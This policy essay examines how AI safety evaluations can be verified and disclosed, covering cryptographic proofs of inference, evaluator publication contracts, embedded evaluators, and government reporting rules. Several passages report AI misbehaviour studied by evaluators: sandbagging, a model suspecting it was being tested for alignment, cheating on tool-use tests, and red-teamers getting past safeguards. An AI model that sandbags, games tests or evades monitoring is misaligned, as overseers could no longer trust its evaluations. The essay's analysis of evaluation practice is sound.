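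In 2024, these proofs were far too slow for a real safety evaluation. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes and a 219-gigabyte key to prove the computation of a single token by a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that rate, proving 100 one-token answers in sequence would have taken more than three days.

The technology has improved a lot since then. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every calculation in a model with 32 billion parameters, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that hides the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token.

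| System | Largest language model | Time to generate a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for one run | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, when run in batches | Yes |

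At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove ten runs of a 322-question test, the size of SecureBio's virology test, in about eight hours if each question and answer fit within 1,024 tokens. That is also the system's limit, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes, so it cannot prove longer tasks, such as hacking tasks in which agents can use millions of tokens. FlashProve also takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally.

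The proofs also apply to a slightly different model. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of the calculations. A proof needs exact whole numbers, so the developer has to build a whole-number version of the model. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 normally generated replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that a developer has swapped models, and a developer that wants to prove its replies has to serve the whole-number version.

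Converting a model to whole numbers may not change its test scores much. Solberg's whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test. But an evaluator would still need to check that the two versions also score similarly on tests of a dangerous capability before applying one version's result to the other.

Checking only a sample of the calculations is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all of the model's intermediate values with a Merkle tree and then reveals one path through the network. Making the commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds for a model with seven billion parameters, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a whole run. The sampling method reveals some weights and intermediate values, though, so it would suit open-weight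 models better than closed ones.

Zero-knowledge proofs hide information from the person checking the proof, but not from the person generating it. In a private safety test, the developer generates the proof because it has the weights, and it needs the questions to do so. An evaluator that wants to hide its questions from the developer therefore still needs an enclave.

Hiding the test from the public also makes the proof less informative. South and colleagues call a result on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum", because a developer could prove a perfect score on a test it had written to be easy. A published hash of the questions lets readers confirm that two models were given the same test, but they still need someone they trust to have looked at the questions.

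### Proving more than the verdict

An evaluator could use an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof to publish verified facts about results it keeps secret. Suppose models A and B both solved 40 of 100 cases and passed, but B solved every case in four of the ten categories. The evaluator could certify that A solved fewer than eight cases in every category. Readers would learn that A has no obvious dangerous specialism without seeing any category scores. The evaluator couldn't certify this for B, and readers who knew it normally made such statements would notice the omission.

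The evaluator could also certify some of the details that readers need to interpret a pass, for example that it gave the model three attempts at each case, used a certain computing budget and tested a version without refusals. In an enclave, these details would be part of the code that the chip measures, so certifying them would take little extra work. The evaluator should decide before the test which facts it will certify, so that it cannot choose only the reassuring ones afterwards.

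### What still needs human judgement

These methods can prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the test measures what it is supposed to. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, FrontierMath's owner could have published a valid proof for every score on the original, faulty problems.

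Outsiders can only partly verify how hard an evaluator tried to elicit a model's abilities. An enclave can certify how many attempts and how much computing the evaluator allowed, but an expert has to judge whether that was enough. The enclave's signature doesn't show whether better elicitation could have raised a low score, or whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

Some of the most informative evaluations have no fixed program to certify. In a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, the important events happen at the bench. SecureBio's scientists spent 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5, also without a fixed program. SecureBio could commit to the transcripts and notes with a hash, but readers would still have to rely on the scientists' choice of questions and their opinion of the answers.

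Somebody also has to decide what a score means. For example, a proof that o3's biology scores were correct would not have shown whether OpenAI was right about how much danger they implied.

An evaluator can get help with these judgements by showing the cases to an independent expert under a confidentiality agreement. A published root would let the expert confirm that these are the cases behind the score, not a better set the evaluator wrote after someone complained.

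## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

Apart from a few legal duties to disclose, the evaluator and the developer decide by contract what may be published. The evaluator probably signed a confidentiality agreement before the test, which limits what it can tell the public. It may also need the developer's permission to show its records to an outside expert. Depending on the agreement's wording, a bad result may never be published.

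### Five kinds of clause

| Clause | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbid the evaluator to reveal what it learned through the work | Publish anything outside the contract's definition of "confidential" |
| Review for accuracy | Read the draft and point out mistakes | Reject the corrections |
| Redaction right | Remove certain kinds of information | Decide everything else, including the conclusions |
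| Approval right | Refuse permission to publish | Publish only what the developer accepts |
| Exit clause | Block the findings | Announce that the review took place |

In practice the clauses overlap. OpenAI describes its review of evaluators' drafts as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the contract excerpts it published in November 2025 require written approval before publication, so OpenAI has the final say when it disagrees with an evaluator about a fact.

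What an evaluator may publish also depends a lot on what counts as confidential. The outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and one excerpt treats a version as unreleased if the public can't use it on the day the evaluator wants to publish. Another lets researchers publish results from a generally available version without approval. An evaluator could therefore report on the launch version once it is out, but would still need approval to publish results from a variant without refusals, which OpenAI doesn't release. Those results show the most about dangerous capabilities. One excerpt lifts most restrictions after two years, except for trade secrets, but few people would still be interested in the model by then.

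The definition in one excerpt includes the terms of the contract, so an evaluator bound by it could not tell readers that the developer had to approve the report. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the excerpts, but readers still can't tell which clauses applied to which evaluator.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared other companies' terms in late 2025, partly from the companies' own survey answers. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish after a company review and possible redaction. At Google DeepMind, outside testers handed over their data and analyses, and the company's experts wrote the reports. The comparison has no information on Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had the most generous terms, letting evaluators publish without approval once the model was out. But the one evaluator it named is subordinate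 to a Chinese government ministry, so even these terms don't guarantee an independent report.

In its May 2026 evaluation playbook, OpenAI goes further and says reports should explain the claim being tested, the content of the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for misleading results. All of this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI states no limit on this exception, so a developer could withhold any item on the list and still follow the playbook.

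The playbook does contain a good example of candour. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). OpenAI published both findings, although the second makes the first harder to trust.

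### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies as "embedded evaluators". Anthropic's Dario Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI backed "editorial independence".

Neither promise ruled out redactions. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei's proposal would let a developer remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI set out its own principles on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

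Reuters reported in October, however, that both companies had sought significant control in private talks over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Its sources, two people familiar with the discussions, said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

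Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. New evaluators would therefore not initially have the independence that Amodei had promised to evaluators in general.

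OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it normally did, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. But OpenAI's sample contracts define "confidential" broadly enough to cover the evaluator's own work. If the same definition applies here, a company could remove most of a report without claiming a right to approve it.

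The contract Reuters saw requires consent to publish confidential information, a term technology companies typically impose on the firms they work with. Such terms are harder to defend for safety evaluators because, unlike most suppliers, they are there to tell the public whether their client's product is dangerous.

The White House document of 29 September didn't explain how independent reviews should work. Evaluators had already proposed their own minimum conditions in an open letter: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

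### What OpenAI and its evaluators agreed in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their publication terms in some detail.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has editorial control over the report from its assessment pilot with OpenAI, with two restrictions. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can see the report in advance and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can say publicly whether the restrictions affected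 its conclusions, and it will report which access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused.

Apollo Research will publish two reports. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the agreement.

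Under a further clause, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken claims by employees, but it also gives the company a veto over facts that Apollo can learn only from staff, such as whether a team had warned management about a problem. Apollo can partly offset the veto by reporting that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explaining how that limits its conclusions.

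Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different role. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

These terms are clearly better than an approval right because they let evaluators tell readers that something is missing. Much of the criticism was about access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

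Access also affects what the public can learn, because an evaluator can't publish something it never saw. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI has too much say over what the evaluators investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the point still holds. Readers can see a redaction, but they can't tell that a developer withheld a document from the evaluator unless the evaluator asked for it and can report the refusal. This is why Transluce's right to publish its refused requests is valuable.

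### Four levels of public disclosure

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, sort public disclosure into four levels. They assume the developer always gets the full findings privately.

| What the public gets | Main benefits | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Least risk of exposing vulnerabilities, trade secrets or the developer's reputation; developers may be most willing to take part | No outside scrutiny, and no public pressure to fix anything |
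| A statement that the review took place, with its purpose and dates | Reviews can't happen entirely out of sight | Readers learn nothing about the findings and may take the statement as reassurance |
| A summary of the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers can judge roughly how much to trust the findings; less work to check for sensitive material than a full report | Readers can't assess the evidence |
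| A detailed report, with methods, specific findings and evidence | Readers can find gaps and tell strong conclusions from tentative ones; other developers can learn from it | More work, more redactions to argue over, and a greater risk of revealing something sensitive |

A summary can mislead even when the evaluator and the developer act in good faith, because they have to agree on what is important. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that caused no harm but revealed a serious weakness. The developer might argue that the summary needn't mention it because nothing happened. This disagreement would be less likely with a detailed report, which would have room for both the incident and the developer's view of it.

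An exit clause can apply to a summary or a detailed report. It lets the developer switch to a lower level of disclosure after seeing the results, so that the public learns only the purpose and dates of the review. This is still better for readers than an approval right with no required announcement, because they know the review took place and can ask why no findings followed. A developer that expects these questions may also be more reluctant to use the clause.

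Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Developers would have a limited time to point out factual errors and a narrow right to redact. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause as a possible way to attract developers, but want guarantees that developers can't block evaluators' findings. This seems the right priority, because a summary that the developer can't block would be more useful than a detailed report that appears only when the results are favorable.

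The three modes fit this scale imperfectly because they concern case-level results, while the levels concern reports. Public reporting includes the result of every case, which a detailed report need not do. SecureBio, for example, described its methods and evidence for GPT-5.5 at length without listing every case. But a table of 100 grades alone would be less informative than a good detailed report, because it would leave out the evaluator's access and the evaluation's limitations.

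Lab-private encrypted reporting is compatible with all four levels, as long as the public report leaves out the case-level results. The evaluator could encrypt the results of model B's 100 cases for the developer and publish either nothing or 30 pages on how it ran the test. Blinded pass/fail reporting falls between a statement and a summary, because it gives readers the verdict, which a statement leaves out, but not the limitations, which a summary includes. Blinded reporting may also conflict with the assumption behind the scale, because the developer may see only the verdict.

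### Who controlled the text of actual reports

The contract only partly determines what an evaluator may publish, as METR's recent reports show. The table compares these reports with the evaluation summaries in OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models.

| Report | Who controlled the public text | What readers can tell about omissions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) | METR, without needing the companies' approval | Some supporting context is missing, but the report doesn't mark each gap |
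| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) | The evaluators, but OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information | The report discusses how significant the redactions are |
| METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's monitoring (October 2026) | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact it | The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
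| Summaries in OpenAI's system cards | OpenAI has the final say | Readers can compare them with the evaluator's own report, if there is one |

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and let it publish without their approval. METR had the most freedom in this case, yet readers can't see exactly where the report omits information. METR and Redwood had less freedom in the Hugging Face report. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. But the evaluators explained the significance of the redactions, so readers can take them into account. Editorial control for evaluators and openness about omissions are therefore separate protections, and a good contract would include both.

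METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. The work took place in July and August, before the chief executives made their promises, so the limited disclosure is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its word. It does show what terms a developer could get when the public wasn't paying attention to them.

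A developer can influence a report without any redactions. METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

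This was an unusually honest admission, and it reveals a problem that contracts can't easily solve. An evaluator with complete editorial control might still soften a sentence because it hopes to be invited back, and readers of the finished report wouldn't notice. Evaluators could reduce the problem by asking colleagues who have no contact with the developer to review the draft, and by publishing a short account of the changes they made at the developer's request.

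### The case for control and the case against

Developers worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also suggest company-managed devices, limits on what evaluators can take away, and waiting periods before evaluators change employers. Regulators already require such waiting periods in nuclear power, banking supervision and auditing.

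None of these measures gives the developer control over a published report. Someone who has spent four months inside OpenAI could tell a rival what they remember whether or not OpenAI had edited their report. So the fear that staff will leak information is a good argument for waiting periods but not for approval rights. The ban on working at two companies at once also has a drawback, because offending a client is riskier for a small evaluator that has no others.

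Trade secrets in the text itself are a better reason for redaction. One of Reuters' sources said that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. Apollo's work is a likely example, because Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their safeguards, and some of the evidence will be in OpenAI's training data. If OpenAI redacts that evidence, readers will have to trust Apollo's conclusion. But a few examples of that data may not reveal much. Charnock and colleagues, citing Apollo's own argument, note that training data of this kind is mainly a concern when companies share it in bulk.

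Developers could also argue that strict terms will discourage them from taking part, since most evaluations are still voluntary. METR and Redwood evidently took this possibility seriously. However, Anthropic's position seems to have moved within three days in October, and by mid-November OpenAI had accepted Transluce's editorial control. That suggests developers will accept stricter terms than they first propose, at least while journalists are interested.

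Evaluators need independence because their reports are worth little without it. Marc Warner runs Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture and Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. He told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. A developer's right to approve the report damages that trust even if the developer never misuses it. Suppose 30 of 100 evaluations find a serious problem, and developers with approval rights get the wording softened in half of those. Readers then see 85 reassuring reports, 15 of which understate a serious problem. Because readers can't tell which 15, they have to assume an 18% chance that any reassuring report is misleading, including the 70 that are accurate. Developers with safe models would therefore benefit from giving up the right.

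Evaluators' dependence on their clients is harder to remove. NPR describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and AI companies, and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off. Part of the dependence is financial. According to the open letter, embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic would also have the right to approve Faculty's reports if it treats Faculty as a new evaluator.

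OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators regardless of their results, and some decline. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Evaluators who decline payment still need access, and the developer chooses who gets it. OpenAI can also review and approve the individual Transluce staff who take part.

It seems justified to give developers a narrow right to redact an evaluation, but not a right to approve its publication. Redaction can protect particular secrets and unfixed vulnerabilities, and evaluators can warn readers about its effects. An approval right protects the same information but also lets the developer remove a conclusion it dislikes.

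### Telling misuse risk from self-protection

A developer might withhold information because it would help an attacker, because it would help a competitor, or because it is embarrassing. Withholding it for the first reason protects the public, while withholding it for the other two mainly protects the company. All three reasons can apply to the same fact, so a company can truthfully cite security for a redaction it would have wanted anyway.

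Suppose an evaluator finds that model B solved every dangerous case in categories 1 to 4, and that its filters missed some harmful prompts. The developer might want to remove several things from the report:

| Missing information | Would it help an attacker? | Would it help a competitor? | Is it embarrassing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which categories B solved completely | Yes | A little | Yes |
| The prompts that got past the filter | Yes, until the developer fixes it | A little | Yes |
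| How the developer trained B | Probably not much | Yes | Perhaps |
| How many hours the evaluator had for the test | No | No | Yes, if it had very few |
| That the developer refused two requests for access | No | No | Yes |

Readers can often tell what kind of fact a report leaves out, which helps them judge why. Misuse risk is unlikely to explain why a report omits the length of the test, the number of attempts or the range of a scoring scale, but it could plausibly explain why a report that gives all of these leaves out only the prompts.

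How long a redaction lasts is another clue to its purpose. A redaction that protects people from an unfixed flaw should end once the flaw is fixed, so a developer that keeps the prompts secret long afterwards probably has another reason. That reason could still be legitimate, for example if the same prompts work on other companies' models or if the evaluator wants to reuse them.

It also matters who gets the unredacted version. A developer worried only about attackers loses little by showing the full report to a few trusted outsiders, but one that wants to avoid embarrassment may resist showing it to anyone. Transluce's full report will go to a committee that is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the board of OpenAI's foundation, so the committee's access is only moderately reassuring.

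A company that publishes details of good results but withholds the same details of bad ones may be protecting its reputation. This is clearest when the details could never help an attacker, such as whether the developer answered the evaluator's recommendations on time. If a company announces this only when the answer is yes, it is protecting its reputation. Withholding details of dangerous capabilities is harder to interpret, because a careful developer and an embarrassed one would both hide the details of categories 1 to 4.

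Evaluators can remove most of this guesswork by labelling each redaction with its reason. An evaluator might report that the developer removed 12 passages: nine because they would help someone misuse the model, two because they contained trade secrets, and one at another company's request. The evaluator could add that one of the trade secrets was important evidence for the main conclusion. These labels would reveal almost nothing to an attacker or a competitor, and the evaluator could refuse to label a passage as a misuse risk if it was merely embarrassing to the developer.

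## Who else can see the details when the public cannot?

An evaluator that keeps details out of its public report can still show them to people who can judge them. Governments are the obvious choice, because they employ experts with security clearances and can pass laws that entitle them to the information. Auditors, other companies and approved researchers could also read the details.

### What the law gives regulators

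Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require reports from developers of the most capable models. The rules differ in how much developers must give the authorities and how much they must publish.

| Rules | What the authorities get | What the public gets | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A full report on each model, with sample cases | A summary, where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
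| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | A report on each new model, with a summary of the risk assessment and its results | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Much the same as in California | 1 January 2027 |

The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter asks them to send a "Model Report" to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they release a model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The code seems to be the only one of the three sets of rules that routinely gives a regulator any cases.

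Five samples can show what a test is like, but they are too few to check the grading. Suppose six of model E's 100 grades are wrong, as in the earlier example of a falsified record. Five random cases have only about a 27% chance of including at least one of the six, compared with 75% for 20 cases. The office's right to ask for more samples is therefore more useful than the five it gets automatically, as long as it has staff who can regrade the extra samples.

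Developers that sign the code also promise to use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They attach the evaluators' reports to their own, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. That condition could be a loophole, because the developer may have written the contract that imposes the obligation. But the code also says that evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, and many of those contracts give them less control than that.

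Developers can remove material from the public summary if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office, a regulator, still gets the unredacted version.

California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessment results and say how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to give the state a fuller version. The state's emergency services office does receive summaries about models that developers use internally, normally every three months. For released models, the law gives state officials no more right than the public to see which cases a model solved.

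The law lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. This is close to labelling each redaction with its reason, though nobody outside the company has to agree with the reason. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which is long enough for a court or investigator to find it after an accident.

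New York amended its law in 2026 to follow California's closely. The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline, which is normally 15 days in California.

Information given to a government can also become public through records requests. California therefore exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. The exemption makes developers more willing to be frank, but it also keeps journalists from finding out what the state knew and failed to act on.

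### What the British and American institutes publish

Most government testing of AI models happens outside these laws. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. They can see much more than a regulator who receives only a summary, because they run the tests themselves.

In early 2024, the UK institute announced that it would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It said it would publish selected results, without proprietary or security-sensitive information. That May, it published results for five models from major developers but identified each one only by a colour, so readers could not tell which model was which. It reported that several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and that all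 five were easy to jailbreak.

Anonymous results help readers judge how fast the technology is advancing. They also don't show attackers which product to target, though this protects little if all the products have the same weakness. But they don't help a hospital decide which model to buy, and they put no pressure on the developer with the worst result. The institute has also published reports on named models. In December 2024, it and its American counterpart released a joint report on their tests of OpenAI's o1. The report compared the model's performance in biology, hacking and software development with that of earlier models.

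The American institute has since become much more secretive, while gaining access to more models. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). About a month later, the White House cited national security and told CAISI to stop publishing reports on advanced models, according to Mahasenan's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (2026). The testing continued, and the results went to other parts of the government.

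By November, the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that members of Congress had asked in August why the public reports had stopped. Two former officials told AP that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

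The institute used to publish useful material that gave attackers very little. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, for example, points to a write-up on how AI models can cheat on tests that involve tool use and how reading transcripts helps catch the cheating. A write-up like this lets other evaluators fix their own tests, and it doesn't identify a dangerous model.

Some results still reach the public through the institute's partners. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions it developed with the institute about chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models. Their accuracy was generally about 50%, with a high of about 67%, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale kept the test data private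 so that developers couldn't train on it. If a partner can publish overall scores on a chemistry test without obvious harm, it is hard to see why national security would require the institute to withhold all its own scores.

### The White House framework

The government's newest arrangement for testing AI models is a classified process for measuring how good they are at hacking. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells several agencies to build it. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

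The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms apply to the government's access. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

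The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but didn't publish it. The order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see the details. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to review the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

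The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a fuller case against the secrecy. It argued that an evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on the developer's claim that a model is safe, and that people can't rely on that opinion if they don't know who the evaluators are, what criteria they used or what they found. Secrecy can also make people suspect that a company got a good result through political connections, or a bad one because it lacked them. And it leaves unclear whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the harm after the government had approved its model.

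Cato accepts that the government should hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It wants the government to hide only those details and to publish the criteria and the definition of a covered model.

The order covers only hacking ability, so part of Cato's criticism, about how people will know that models have no serious misalignment, falls outside its scope. The order's main practical benefit is to warn defenders, which secret results can do. But secret results can't reassure anyone else, so neither the government nor a developer should cite an unpublished review as evidence that a model is safe.

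Although the threshold is secret, the order lets a few people learn about the assessments, including the developers who might adjust their models to fall just below the threshold. The order excludes the public, even though the public can't adjust any models.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four agencies on 1 September to get the framework and related records, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without congressional oversight. On 30 October, the government refused to hand over anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

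The government's reasons appear in a letter that Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. It found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full:

| Records | Grounds for withholding them |
|---|---|
| The framework itself (seven pages) | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal government discussions and legal advice |
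| A draft executive order (seven pages), which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | The privacy of internal discussions and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners (46 pages) | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and no part of any record can be safely released on its own. This claim is plausible for a list of trusted partners, which could show an attacker which organisations have early access to a powerful model. It is less plausible for all seven pages of the framework, which a group of companies had reviewed in August. The third row also combines protecting the public with protecting business, since the partners' names come from the AI companies' customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

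### A study that the government did not publish

Officials can also withhold results for reasons unrelated to attackers. In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where teams tried to get around the safeguards of Meta's Llama model and AI products from three other companies. Over two days, they found 139 new ways to do it, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*. NIST never published the completed report.

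Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that officials held the report back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult even under President Biden. One participant suspected that the new administration disliked the study's connection with diversity and inclusion. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the only explanations come from these sources. Nobody quoted in the article said the report was too dangerous to publish.

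The organisers later described the exercise in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier NIST contest with 457 entrants. The testers tried to make each product break rules in six categories of risk, and judged how useful NIST's list of risks was for this kind of work. The organisers call the results scientifically significant but don't say how many weaknesses the teams found. They name NIST as a partner in the earlier contest, but attribute the Arlington exercise to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

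NIST could have published a lot without revealing any methods. A table of 24 numbers, covering four companies' products in six categories, would have shown roughly where the safeguards were weakest. If that seemed too revealing, NIST could have published only the total of 139, which would have shown that such products were easy to break. The study also found that some categories in NIST's list were too vague to use. Publishing that criticism would have helped every company following the list without helping attackers.

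The companies had representatives at the event, so they could probably start fixing the problems. Everyone else had to wait until a journalist found out. An evaluator that works with a government agency should therefore keep the right to publish a summary if the agency hasn't done so by an agreed date. Sending the results to a second body, such as an agency in another country, would also make it harder for one government to suppress them.

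### One audit and two reports

Accountants in the United States have a standard way of reporting one examination to two audiences. A SOC 2 report covers how a company protects its customers' data. In the more thorough version, the auditor tests the company's controls over several months, then lists each test and its result, including failures. The report is only for readers who know enough to understand it, such as customers, business partners and regulators.

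A SOC 3 report can come from the same examination as a SOC 2 report. It gives the auditor's opinion and a short description of the system, but leaves out the individual tests and results. The company can post it on its website for anyone to read, while a customer who wants the SOC 2 report normally has to ask for it and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

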